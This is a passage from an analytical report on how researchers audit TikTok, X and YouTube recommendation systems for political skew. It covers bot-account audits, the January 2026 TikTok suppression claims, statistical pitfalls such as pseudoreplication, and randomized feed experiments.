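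These results make it unlikely that TikTok was simply showing everyone the most popular political videos. But a recommender predicts how each user will react, while public totals combine everyone's reactions. Suppose Democrats watch an attack on their own party for 12 seconds before swiping away, and Republicans watch an attack on theirs for 6 seconds. If nobody likes or comments on either video, the two can have identical public figures. A system that ranks by predicted viewing time would still show Democrats more attacks on their own party than it showed Republicans on theirs.

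TikTok doesn't publish real users' viewing times, and the test accounts couldn't reveal them. The accounts watched every recommended video for the same few seconds, so TikTok's predictions about them had to come from the accounts' training and from the behaviour of real users with similar histories.

The researchers came closest to testing this explanation by comparing comments across party lines. Republicans wrote 12.9 percent of the comments on Democratic videos, and Democrats wrote 8.5 percent of the comments on Republican videos. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the wrong direction to explain the skew. This is some evidence against the idea that Democrats are keener on the other side's videos, but someone who watches an attack in annoyance may never comment.

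Ibrahim and colleagues also calculated how strong a hidden signal would have to be to produce the skew by itself. Republican videos did better than Democratic ones on comments, likes, shares and views, and the best combination of the four explained 5.7 percent of the gap. A hidden signal would have to favour Republican videos at least 9.4 times as strongly, and the preprint described this as unlikely.

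The multiple is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the lead it multiplies was only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hidden lead of about 0.2 would be enough. Democratic videos had a lead of 0.16 on one of the public measures, whether the channel was verified, so a hidden lead of 0.2 would be large but possible.

### A skew made mostly of attacks

Support for the opposing party contributed little to the difference in what the two groups saw from the other side.

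| Share of recommendations | Democratic accounts | Republican accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the account's own party | 14.2% | 5.8% |
| Support for the opposing party | 2.9% | 2.3% |

A platform could deliberately help Republicans by spreading attacks on Democrats. But an engagement-based system would produce the same results if there were more attacks on Democrats than on Republicans, or if attacks on Democrats held Democrats' attention longer. The preprint counts 1,949 different videos attacking Democrats and 1,177 attacking Republicans. TikTok had recommended all of these videos, so the counts don't establish which kind creators made more of.

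The labels also complicate the result. Every attack on Democrats counted as Republican-aligned, whoever made it, so a left-wing video condemning the Biden administration over Gaza would be included. Among the labelled videos about Israel and Gaza, 239 attacked Democrats and only 17 supported Republicans, which suggests that some of the critics were not Republicans. This can explain only part of the skew, since those 239 videos were about 12 percent of all attacks on Democrats.

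The channels used to train the two groups of accounts also differed in more than party. The researchers matched Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes, but eight of the twelve Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators. TikTok may therefore have treated one group of accounts as interested in politicians and the other as interested in commentators. If commentators post more videos that suit the For You feed, the second group would see more videos like those it was trained on, regardless of party. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their accounts could have inherited such differences.

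In a survey of 1,008 American TikTok users, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that their feeds had shifted towards their own party. This is consistent with the audit, but the news could also explain it. The question covered the 12 months from March 2024, which included Trump's victory and return to office, so almost any feed that followed the news would have contained more about Trump by the end.

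### Followers and strangers on X

For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara created 120 accounts on X during the same election and set each account's politics by whom it followed instead of what it viewed. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning media and politicians, thirty followed right-leaning ones, thirty followed a balance of both, and thirty followed nobody. Following only media and politicians kept other interests out of the comparison, although few real people follow nothing else.

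In an audit of X, left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts both saw mostly posts from their own side, according to a summary in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026). This is partly because each account followed users on that side. The posts X adds from users an account doesn't follow are better evidence of how its recommender behaves. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reports that right-leaning authors gained the most from being shown to accounts that didn't follow them.

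Efstratiou and colleagues investigated why such a lean might arise, using the feeds of real Twitter users from February 2023. They compared the ranked feed with the chronological one and found that right-leaning authors gained more visibility from ranking than others did. The advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating an author's posts were, whether the author was verified, and whether Elon Musk had replied to or shared the author's posts. This is consistent with an algorithm that promotes a style of posting regardless of party.

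Adjusting for Musk's attention could hide deliberate steering, however. February 2023 was also when Twitter's engineers boosted Musk's posts. In a politically balanced sample of 376 users, his posts appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones. If the boost brought readers to authors he replied to, part of those authors' advantage came from deliberate steering.

### When the training doesn't take

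An audit can also find no lean because the platform never detected the accounts' politics. Yan and Wu ran into this problem in a TikTok pilot. Their accounts passively watched a large random selection of partisan election videos, and the feeds showed no meaningful political personalisation. For three days, Yan and Wu then had each account search for five channels a day by name, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and watch ten videos from each.

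After up to two more days of training for some accounts, 17 of 20 passed a test that required more than 35 percent of their recommended videos to be political and videos from their own side to outnumber those from the other. Yan and Wu credit the searches, which are a clear signal of what a user wants. But their new routine also concentrated the viewing on five channels, so repetition may have contributed. Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts watched up to 50 videos from each channel and did develop political feeds.

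The accounts that passed had nearly symmetrical feeds. Left-leaning accounts received 45 percent left-leaning and 5 percent right-leaning videos, while right-leaning accounts received 41 percent right-leaning and 6 percent left-leaning ones. These results show no sign of the Republican skew from the election campaign, but they don't refute it, because Yan and Wu collected their data in April 2025, trained the accounts differently, and had only about 60 videos per account.

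The study mainly examined whether TikTok personalises comments. The 17 trained accounts and five untrained ones opened the comments on the same 65 election videos from centrist channels. They saw nearly the same comments, with an average overlap above 0.92 on the Jaccard index for every video. But on more than a quarter of the videos, the order of the comments differed noticeably more between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts than within each group.

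It is much less certain that the order favored comments from each account's own side. Only five of the videos with strong reordering had a reasonable mix of left-leaning and right-leaning comments, and all five came from the broadcaster C-SPAN. Right-leaning accounts sometimes saw right-leaning comments nearer the top, but the results for left-leaning comments were inconsistent. Yan and Wu made 100 comparisons between the groups, covering ten positions on five videos for two kinds of comment. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about five would look significant by chance. They describe this part as exploratory.

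### How quickly the results age

Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months rerunning earlier TikTok audits. They had to rewrite the software because the website had changed, and add handling for advertisements and live streams. When they repeated some of their own tests soon afterward, they reached the same conclusions, so the method can give stable results in the short term, even though the older findings no longer held after three years.

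They also found that following someone through TikTok's website seemed to have no effect, even for ordinary accounts. An audit that followed people this way could wrongly conclude that TikTok's recommender ignores whom people follow. If TikTok recognises an account as automated, it may ignore other actions too. Comparing two groups of test accounts helps somewhat, since this should affect both groups equally, but the results may then describe how TikTok treats bots.

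Audits have produced different results even on how much political content TikTok shows. In *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 accounts around the 2024 election. Accounts that engaged only with news and politics received, on average, fewer than 0.3 news videos and about 1.6 other political videos per session. Pecher and colleagues found that politics filled most of the feed of politically trained accounts from the second day. The two teams worked at different times and used different scripts, and either difference could have contributed to the gap.

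Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't repeat their test after the election because TikTok increased its detection of bots after November 11. Their results cover only the first week of use for accounts with a stated age in the early twenties that never like anything and watch every video for about the same time. Bots that replay real people's histories behave more naturally, but they allow less of the control that makes a mirrored comparison possible.

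### From a lopsided feed to a claim of steering

The TikTok audit is good evidence that new accounts trained this way received lopsided feeds during the campaign. Both groups scrolled in the same way, so the difference came from how TikTok's system responded to their training. But *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the researchers' own account of the project, says that the findings "don't tell us that TikTok deliberately put its thumb on the scale".

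Timing is little help in detecting deliberate steering. The overall gap between the two groups stayed fairly stable over the 27 weeks, although Trump joined TikTok in June and Harris in July. There is no sign of a strong new rule introduced during the campaign, but one could have been in place since before April.

The same team had audited YouTube in an earlier study and found a left-leaning skew in its American recommendations, so the team's method doesn't always produce a Republican lean. But if political skews turn up on different platforms and in different directions, they may be common in systems that nobody has steered. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulated ranker, which learned only from likes and retweets, also favoured one side. Differences between the two audiences alone could make the feeds lopsided, as with the mirrored accounts in the earlier example.

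Nobody has measured how large a gap ordinary rivalries produce. Researchers could do so with a placebo test that runs the same audit on supporters of rival football teams or owners of rival phone brands. If many of 20 such pairs differed by 10 points, a gap of 11.5 points between the parties would be unremarkable. If none differed by more than 3, ordinary differences between audiences would be a much less convincing explanation. Even then, a rule unrelated to party could be responsible, such as one that favours commentators over officeholders.

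## Can public view counts reveal suppression?

Public view counts show how often real people watched a post, while test accounts show what a platform recommends to invented users. Anyone can read view counts, so people who suspect suppression often cite them first. A dispute over TikTok in January 2026 began with posts that showed zero views.

On January 22, TikTok's US business passed to a joint venture in which its Chinese parent, ByteDance, kept 19.9 percent. Oracle, which hosts the app and whose co-founder Larry Ellison is a longtime supporter of President Trump, took 15 percent. On January 24, federal agents in Minneapolis killed a protester named Alex Pretti. On January 25, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Taking Claims of Anti-Trump Censorship on TikTok Seriously*, users began reporting that videos mentioning "Trump", "Epstein", "Israel" or "ICE" (the US immigration enforcement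 agency) had no views hours after posting.

Harter describes two cases in *'It's time to investigate'*. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, got no views on a video about his proposal to let people sue ICE agents, although his videos usually get thousands. He called TikTok "state controlled media". Preston Stewart, who makes informational videos about war and has 1.3 million followers, also had a video with no views, and two others disappeared. He thought the problem was "affecting everyone".

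TikTok blamed a winter storm that had cut the power at an Oracle data centre. PetaPixel's *After a Disastrous First Week, TikTok US Says its Service is Restored* (2026) reports the company's later statement that the failure had affected tens of thousands of servers and disrupted posting, discovery and view counts. Engadget's *A TikTok US power outage caused a 'cascading systems failure'* (2026) quotes its explanation that a count of zero was "a display error caused by server timeouts". If so, people who took the zeros as a sign of suppression were misreading a display error.

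A broken counter can't explain every complaint. Some users who tried to send the word "Epstein" in a private message got a warning that it might violate TikTok's guidelines, which isn't an obvious result of a power cut. WYSU (2026) reports that the block was inconsistent when NPR tested it, and that TikTok was still looking for the cause.

California governor Gavin Newsom announced a review on January 26 and asked the state's justice department to determine whether TikTok had broken the law. His office said it had "independently confirmed instances" of suppressed criticism of Trump but didn't elaborate, according to Reuters' *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California announced investigation into TikTok over alleged censorship* (2026) lists the inquiry as "under deliberation" as of January 27, and neither office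 appears to have published a result. Techdirt's *Hey Gavin Newsom! Investigating TikTok’s Moderation Is Just As Unconstitutional* argues that the First Amendment would protect TikTok even if it had favoured Trump on purpose. If that is right, the inquiry may never produce evidence about the cause.

### Immigration videos and recipes

For Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), eight researchers, several of them at New York University's Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics, checked whether the disruption had singled out political videos. They tracked public videos from January 1 to 29 whose descriptions or metadata contained "ice", "alex pretti" or "renee good", the name of a woman an ICE agent had killed in Minneapolis. They compared these with videos matching the keywords "trump" and "epstein" and two non-political keywords, "recipe" and "oscar".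 The data covered more than 100,000 videos, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026).

The number of new posts on every topic fell almost to zero on January 25, the day of the outage, and posts about ICE and the two killings recovered about 24 hours later. Total views also fell sharply for both political and non-political keywords, then began to recover. A rule against criticism of ICE would not be expected to affect non-political topics such as recipes. The timing also favours TikTok's explanation, because the fall coincided with the outage rather than the change of owners three days earlier.

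This is good evidence against a broad block on political videos, but it could easily miss a narrow one. Suppose people post 10,000 videos about ICE a day, 6,000 of them critical, and TikTok blocks one in 20 of the critical ones. The total falls by 300, or 3 percent, which would be hard to notice in a month when the news kept changing how much people posted about ICE. The keywords also don't distinguish critics from supporters, so a rise in pro-Trump videos could hide a fall in anti-Trump ones.

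Guinaudeau, Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to private messages, so they couldn't test the claim about "Epstein" there, and that they couldn't check whether individual For You feeds had become less political. They therefore conclude that an outage "more likely explains" the anomalies, without ruling out a change to the recommender. TikTok told NPR that it had not changed the algorithm under its new owners. Benjamin Guinaudeau replied that "we can't verify it", and that researchers would see a massive change but would find subtle ones nearly impossible to detect.

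The researchers also warn of a "Suspect's Dividend", meaning that a company loses less by favouring the government if people will accuse it of doing so anyway. The accusations in January don't seem to have hurt TikTok much. Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026) reports an estimate that daily uninstalls rose 130 percent over five days, while the average number of daily users grew by 2 percent.

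### Half a million observations of 67 accounts

Ibrahim and Girmay looked for a subtler difference. From April 3 to 28 of that year, they recorded the public counts of views, likes, comments, shares and saves every hour for 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts. They had chosen the accounts beforehand to represent both sides of three topics: immigration enforcement, Trump, and Israel and Palestine. Three language models identified the videos on each topic, and the researchers assigned each video to a side based on its account's known position. They measured reach as views per 1,000 followers.

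This produced 556,946 hourly observations. When the researchers pooled the observations on each topic, the anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian sides appeared to have less reach than their opponents. The table gives the p-value for three ways of counting the same data. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the side made no difference to reach.

| What counts as one observation | Trump | Israel and Palestine |
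|---|---|---|
| One video in one hour | Too small for the software to represent | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ |
| One video | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One account | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The hourly figures look like overwhelming proof of suppression, and the account figures show no sign of it.

The error in the hourly analysis is pseudoreplication, which means treating repeated measurements of the same thing as independent observations. If we take four creators whose videos get different numbers of views and randomly label two "left" and two "right", the two with the most views will get the same label one time in three. Comparing four creators therefore gives us almost no evidence about left and right. Recording the view count of each creator's latest video every hour for 100 hours gives us 200 observations on each side. If every count on one side is higher than every count on the other, a standard test gives a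 p-value below 10⁻⁶⁰, but the extra rows are only more evidence that these four creators differ from one another.

Statisticians measure the problem with the design effect, the factor by which repetition inflates the apparent sample:

design effect = 1 + (observations per video − 1) × correlation

Ibrahim and Girmay had 173,050 observations of 940 videos on the three topics, or about 184 per video. Counts of the same video at different hours had a correlation of 0.98. The design effect is therefore 1 + 183 × 0.98 ≈ 180, so the 173,050 observations contain about as much information as 960 independent ones. Even 960 is too high for a comparison of the two sides, because the videos came from only a few dozen accounts.

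The researchers then measured how often each test gives a false alarm. They shuffled the side labels among the accounts 3,000 times, which removes any real link between side and reach, and reran the tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, the account-level test found a "significant" gap in about 4 percent of the shuffles, while the hourly test found one in 95 percent.

A test with that false-alarm rate is nearly worthless. Even if it never missed real suppression, a positive result would raise the probability of suppression only from 20 percent to about 21 percent.

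Pseudoreplication explains only part of the discrepancy. Ibrahim and Girmay measured the gap with Cliff's δ, which compares every account on one side with every account on the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first account has more reach, minus the share in which the second does. For Trump, δ was 0.08 between accounts, so the pro-Trump account had more reach in about 54 percent of pairs. Between videos, δ was 0.40, and repetition alone would not enlarge the gap like this. A likely reason is that comparing videos gives more weight to accounts that post a lot. One account contributed 164 videos on a topic, while some contributed only one.

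### Size, age and language

The pro-Palestinian accounts also had more followers, with a median of 274,000 compared with 75,000 for the pro-Israeli accounts. On this topic, accounts with more followers got hardly any more views, so dividing views by followers gave larger accounts lower scores. If a video from each median account gets 50,000 views, the pro-Israeli account scores 667 views per 1,000 followers and the pro-Palestinian account scores 182.

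The videos' ages favoured the same side. The typical pro-Israeli video was 128 hours old when the researchers first recorded it, while the typical pro-Palestinian one was less than an hour old and had few views. Pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic and pro-Israeli accounts almost never did, so the comparison was partly between different audiences. Among English videos alone, the gap between accounts was slightly in the opposite direction and not significant.

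Ibrahim and Girmay also modelled the views of individual videos, adjusting for followers, age and similarities between videos from the same account. They estimate that pro-Trump videos got about 2.3 times as many views as comparable anti-Trump ones. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 10 percent fewer views to six times as many, and a p-value of 0.22 after a correction for the small number of accounts. They are right not to call this a detection, but a best estimate of more than double is a poor basis for telling anti-Trump creators that nothing is happening to them.

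### What the study could have missed

The account-level results exclude a δ above 0.49 for Trump and 0.51 for Israel and Palestine. Ibrahim and Girmay describe this as ruling out "moderate-to-large" effects, but that description is too reassuring because the results don't exclude effects just below those limits.

To translate δ into views, suppose that reach follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with two-thirds of accounts getting between a third of the typical reach and three times the typical reach. If TikTok secretly halved the reach of every account on one side, δ would be about 0.34. That is well within the range the study can't exclude, even though losing half their audience would be a substantial loss for a creator.

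The design compares opposing sides, so it would also miss a penalty that fell equally on both. One of the January complaints was that TikTok was showing less political content altogether. The study provides little evidence about immigration enforcement, the topic at the centre of that dispute, because the accounts chosen for it posted only 21 relevant videos.

At the account level, anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts still got more likes, shares and saves per view than their opponents, but about as many comments. The δ for total engagement per view was 0.51 for Trump and 0.64 for Israel and Palestine, and the latter gap remained when the researchers looked only at English videos. They suggest that these accounts have more mobilised audiences, and say the direction of the gap is inconsistent with a visibility penalty.

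That inference is weak, because a penalty can raise engagement per view. Suppose TikTok shows a video to 1,000 followers, 15 percent of whom like it, and 9,000 strangers, 5 percent of whom do. The video gets 600 likes from 10,000 views, or 6 percent. If TikTok instead withholds the video from two-thirds of the strangers, it gets 300 likes from 4,000 views, or 7.5 percent. The video loses 60 percent of its views, but its like rate rises because followers make up a larger share of the remaining viewers.

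If the ranking rewards engagement, videos that earn more likes and shares per view should spread further than their rivals. If they spread only equally far, something may be holding them back, or TikTok may give more weight to viewing time, which the public counts don't include. Ibrahim and Girmay acknowledge that higher engagement doesn't by itself rule out suppression. The gap in engagement is useful in their study mainly because it shows that a sample this small can reveal a difference of that size.

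### Hashtags, totals and bugs

Earlier claims about suppression often used even less suitable units. In the 2023 hashtag report that critics answered with placebos, the Network Contagion Research Institute, a US research group, compared total posts under 60 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. It concluded from the lopsided ratios that TikTok was probably acting deliberately. Ibrahim and Girmay object that the institute gave no measure of uncertainty and didn't adjust for the platforms' ages, the countries where they were available or who used them. Age matters a great deal for lifetime totals, since a hashtag about a 2014 protest could have collected three years of Instagram posts before TikTok was available outside China.

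The critics at the Cato Institute and the Washington Post were right to use placebo hashtags, but a placebo is informative only if its history resembles that of the suspected topic. A recipe hashtag, which people use every year, is a poor guide to the ratio to expect for a protest that ended before one of the platforms launched.

Totals can mislead within one platform too. Ibrahim and Girmay cite a 2025 analysis of TikTok videos about Israel and Gaza in which the average pro-Palestinian video had nearly five times as many views as the average pro-Israeli one, but the median pro-Palestinian video had fewer views than the median pro-Israeli one. A few very popular videos can produce this pattern. Which side TikTok appears to boost therefore depends on whether one compares averages or medians.

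Platforms often say that an apparent shadow ban was a bug, as Twitter did about its search suggestions. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2021) examined that explanation with data on 2.5 million Twitter profiles, checking individual accounts instead of comparing totals. Outsiders can test such a claim by checking whether hidden accounts are concentrated in particular groups. If a bug hides 1 percent of accounts at random, about one account in any group of 100 should be hidden, whatever its members post and whoever they talk to. Finding 20 hidden accounts in a group of that size would be very strong evidence against a random bug.

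Even if view counts revealed suppression, that would not be strong evidence of a political motive. Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023) repeatedly tested about 25,000 US Twitter accounts for shadow bans and, according to Ibrahim and Girmay's summary, found that the bans were rare and concentrated among accounts that behaved like bots. A rule against spam would produce that pattern, as would a faulty spam filter, since software faults often affect accounts that have something in common.

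### Making a study credible

Researchers studying reach should decide what counts as one observation before they look for a gap. If the claim is that TikTok treats one side's accounts worse, each account is one observation. If the claim is that it demotes particular posts, Ibrahim and Girmay recommend counting each post separately but using a model that allows for similarities between posts by the same person. In either case, researchers should report the design effect so that readers can see how many independent observations the data effectively contain.

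Before attributing a difference in view counts to politics, researchers also need to compare accounts of similar size, videos of similar age, and posts in the same language and region. Ibrahim and Girmay tried to balance account sizes when they chose their sample, but the sizes still differed greatly on one topic, so trying to balance the sample at the start isn't enough.

They also recommend registering the analysis in advance and publishing the results of every reasonable alternative. They ran 24 defensible versions of their own analysis, covering both reach and engagement. Of these, 19 gave a significant result, and the results didn't all point the same way. A researcher who published only one of the 24 could have supported nearly any conclusion without making anything up.

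A study that finds no gap should state how large a gap it could have missed. Under the same assumption about how much accounts vary, a study would need about 45 accounts on each side for an 80 percent chance of detecting that TikTok had halved one side's reach. Detecting a 20 percent cut would take about 400 on each side. Ibrahim and Girmay had between 12 and 17 on each side of their two main topics. Recording those accounts every minute instead of every hour would have added almost no new information, even though it would have produced 60 times as many rows.

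## What do experiments on real users and feeds add?

More data can't fix a comparison between groups that differ in ways nobody measured. Ibrahim and Girmay could adjust for the size of an account and the age of its videos, but they had no measure of how loyal its viewers were. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning users at random. If researchers toss a coin for each user to choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, the two groups will have roughly the same tastes, ages and moods, and will also be similar in traits nobody thought to record. The remaining differences shrink as the groups grow. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the feed caused the difference.

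Researchers can't always assign people at random, either because they don't control the platform or because they want to study users with years of history. They can instead build a counterfactual for comparison, as Kaplan and colleagues did by cloning TikTok accounts. Both random assignment and this method can show that a system causes a skew, but not that anyone intended it.

### What YouTube would have played next

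When someone watches a lot of far-right videos on YouTube, their viewing history reflects both their own choices and the site's recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) separated the two by using automated accounts that replayed a real person's history and then followed YouTube's recommendations.

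The histories came from a panel of nearly 88,000 Americans whose desktop browsing the research firm Nielsen recorded from October 2021 to December 2022. For each of 125 histories, four bots first watched the same 60 videos from that history. One bot then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always played the top video in the sidebar, one picked from the sidebar at random, and one picked from the homepage at random. The researchers scored each video's politics by its channel. They attributed the gap between the real person's path and a rule-following bot's path to the person's own preferences.

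Heavy viewers of far-right channels accounted for only about 1 percent of the histories, so the researchers chose 93 of the 125 people from this group. They sorted people by the first 60 videos alone, because using all 120 would have selected people who kept watching far-right videos and so exaggerated the gap.

Who chose the videos made little difference for centrist viewers. For far-right viewers, all three rule-following bots ended up with more moderate videos than the real person went on to watch. The gap widened by 0.002 to 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08, so 30 such videos would widen it by about one standard deviation. A similar test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

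After several far-right videos in quick succession, bots that followed the recommendations also watched less partisan material than real people with the same history. Earlier research had found that people go on to watch more far-right videos after such a burst, which could mean that YouTube recommends too many in response. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude instead that the burst reflects a change in the viewer's taste.

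They describe the recommender's role as "if anything" a moderating one. This is good evidence that YouTube, at least since 2019, doesn't push passive viewers toward extreme videos, but it doesn't show that the recommender plays no part in what extreme viewers watch. Suppose 6 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right, and a viewer picks one of those six half the time. A bot that picks at random gets 20 percent far-right videos and the viewer gets 50 percent, so the method attributes the 30-point gap to preference. Yet every far-right video the viewer watched came from the sidebar, and the viewer might have watched something else if the sidebar had offered none. Recommendations from before the recorded history began may also have shaped the viewer's tastes.

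The bot experiments also can't show whether an effect comes from a feedback loop or from steering. In 2019 YouTube changed its recommender in ways that it said cut viewing of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70 percent. The moderating effect could therefore come from deliberate steering, or from ordinary prediction if most people who watch far-right videos also watch plenty of other things. The researchers found no consistent effect on the popularity of the videos, so there is little support for a third explanation, that recommendations simply drift towards whatever is popular.

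### How long YouTube remembers

The same team used the method to measure how quickly recommendations adapt when a viewer's taste changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to the history of someone who watched mainstream channels. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar looked like a centrist's. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still showed a few far-right videos when the test ended 60 videos later.

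When the bots began with 120 far-right videos instead of 30, the sidebar adapted just as fast, but the homepage took longer. As with the two kinds of memory in the earlier cooking example, the sidebar behaves like a system with a short memory, while the homepage still gives weight to old views.

Far-right videos faded faster here than some rejected topics did on TikTok. The platforms may well differ, but these bots had also switched to watching something else, while the TikTok accounts had not. The bots also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, and a system that gives less weight to older views might respond differently to someone who changes slowly.

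### Turning the ranked feed on and off

Bots can show what a platform recommends, but not how those recommendations affect people. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American X users to a ranked or a chronological feed in the summer of 2023 and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. The researchers didn't need X's cooperation because users could already choose between the two feeds. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

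About three-quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed, which is X's default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The study could therefore test both turning the ranked feed on and turning it off. The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with people who began on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Turning the ranked feed on | Turning it off |
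|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how warmly they felt toward the two parties.

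A study that measures many attitudes will find some effects by chance, so the researchers also combined all the policy and news questions into one index. Turning the ranked feed on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations to the right. Turning the feed off moved it 0.02 to the right, with a margin of error of about 0.04, whereas undoing the first effect would have moved it 0.12 to the left. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two experiments.

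### Why turning it off didn't undo it

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people keep following accounts they discover through the ranked feed. The researchers collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants. Among those who began on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of people who switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed. They also calculated that the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed would contain about 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts.

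Recommendations can create a feedback loop through the list of accounts a user chooses to follow. The system recommends a stranger's post, the user follows the stranger, and the stranger's posts then appear even in an unranked feed. Someone who turns off the ranked feed after years of use therefore keeps a list partly shaped by its recommendations.

The follow lists probably aren't the whole explanation. By the study's classification, only about 10 percent of the people who began on the ranked feed followed any conservative account, and the other 90 percent didn't move left either when they turned that feed off. People may keep the opinions they formed from what they saw, even after they stop seeing it.

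The two groups of users may also have been different kinds of people. The researchers randomised the switch, but not which feed people had been using beforehand. Those who had actively chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and keener on news. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but it couldn't adjust for traits the survey didn't measure, such as a desire for control. The comparison between the two experiments is therefore observational, even though each is sound by itself.

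The result also creates a problem for studies that use a chronological feed as their baseline. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* compared the first ten tweets in the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The ranked tweets expressed more anger and more hostility towards the other political party. The paper warns that ranking also influences whom people follow, which gradually changes the chronological feed too. If so, the difference between the two feeds understates the effect of ranking.

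### Was the lean Musk's doing?

Gauthier and colleagues also recorded what the two feeds contained, using a browser extension that several hundred participants installed. The ranked feed had a higher share of conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1 percent versus 14.6 percent) and a slightly higher share of liberal posts (33.0 percent versus 32.0 percent). It had a much lower share of posts by news organisations (11 percent versus 27 percent) and a higher share by political activists (27 percent versus 22 percent).

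Huszár and colleagues had already found a lean to the right before Elon Musk owned Twitter, in a randomised comparison that used a group the company had kept on the chronological feed since 2016. The lean in the later experiment may therefore not be Musk's doing, even though he had bought the company the previous autumn and endorsed Donald Trump a year after the experiment.

The lean predates Musk's ownership, but he could still have increased it. The two studies measured it too differently to show whether it grew. Gauthier and colleagues write that the effects they found depend on "the platform owner's preferences", which is plausible, but their experiment could not test this.

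This kind of experiment assigns people to a whole system, so it measures the combined effect of the system's parts but can't separate them. The feed in the summer of 2023 combined a trained model, a set of engagement weights, and policy terms such as the bonus for paid checkmarks that Bekavac and Mayer found in that year's code. Posts in the ranked feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, which is consistent with a lean that comes from engagement. The checkmark bonus could also have contributed if conservative authors were more likely to pay for a checkmark.

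Researchers outside a platform can test the effect of one kind of post by altering users' feeds themselves. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), X users installed a browser extension. For a week, it reordered some users' feeds to show more posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and other users' feeds to show fewer. Those who saw more felt colder towards the other party afterwards than people whose feeds the extension left unchanged. This shows that such posts affect people, whatever put them in the feed, but not how many of them X's own ranking adds.

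### A pattern that looks targeted

A later study of X offers the clearest example of a feed that seems aimed at one group but may not be. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports the finding, mentioned at the start, that X tends to amplify posts that clash with a user's values. The study's 715 users took part in September and October 2024, shortly before the presidential election.

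The researchers asked people how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. They then checked which posts the ranked feed was more likely to select from the accounts each person followed. This removes the influence of whom people follow, at least at that moment. They compared rankings of values using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for opposite rankings.

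Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that ranking amplified correlated negatively with people's own, at −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats, and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats, at about −0.20, but slightly positive for Republicans.

X's system amplified posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition, and it demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature. A Democrat who noticed this could reasonably suspect that X was pushing conservative values at people who didn't want them.

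Epstein and colleagues propose a different explanation based on how people argue. Both parties' supporters tended to like and repost posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and those that Democrats replied to went slightly against their values, presumably because Democrats were often objecting. Replies were only 6.8 percent of all engagement, but according to X's 2023 documentation, a predicted reply had up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, 7 replies count about twice as much as 93 likes.

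Suppose a feed scores each post by adding the chance of a like, with a weight of 1, to the chance of a reply, with a weight of 27. A user has a 10 percent chance of liking a post that fits their values and never replies to one. They never like a post that clashes with their values, but have a 1 percent chance of replying to it in annoyance. The agreeable post scores 0.10 and the annoying one 0.27, so the annoying post ranks higher. If the user replies to it, the system has one more reply to learn from. For a second user who differs only in replying to 0.3 percent of annoying posts, the annoying post scores 0.08 and the agreeable one ranks higher.

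If the first user is a typical Democrat and the second a typical Republican, the same formula fills the feeds of one party's supporters with posts they object to, but not the feeds of the other's, even though no line of the code refers to politics. X chose the weight of 27, but under the rough test this wouldn't count as steering if X would have been just as content with a feed full of friendly replies.

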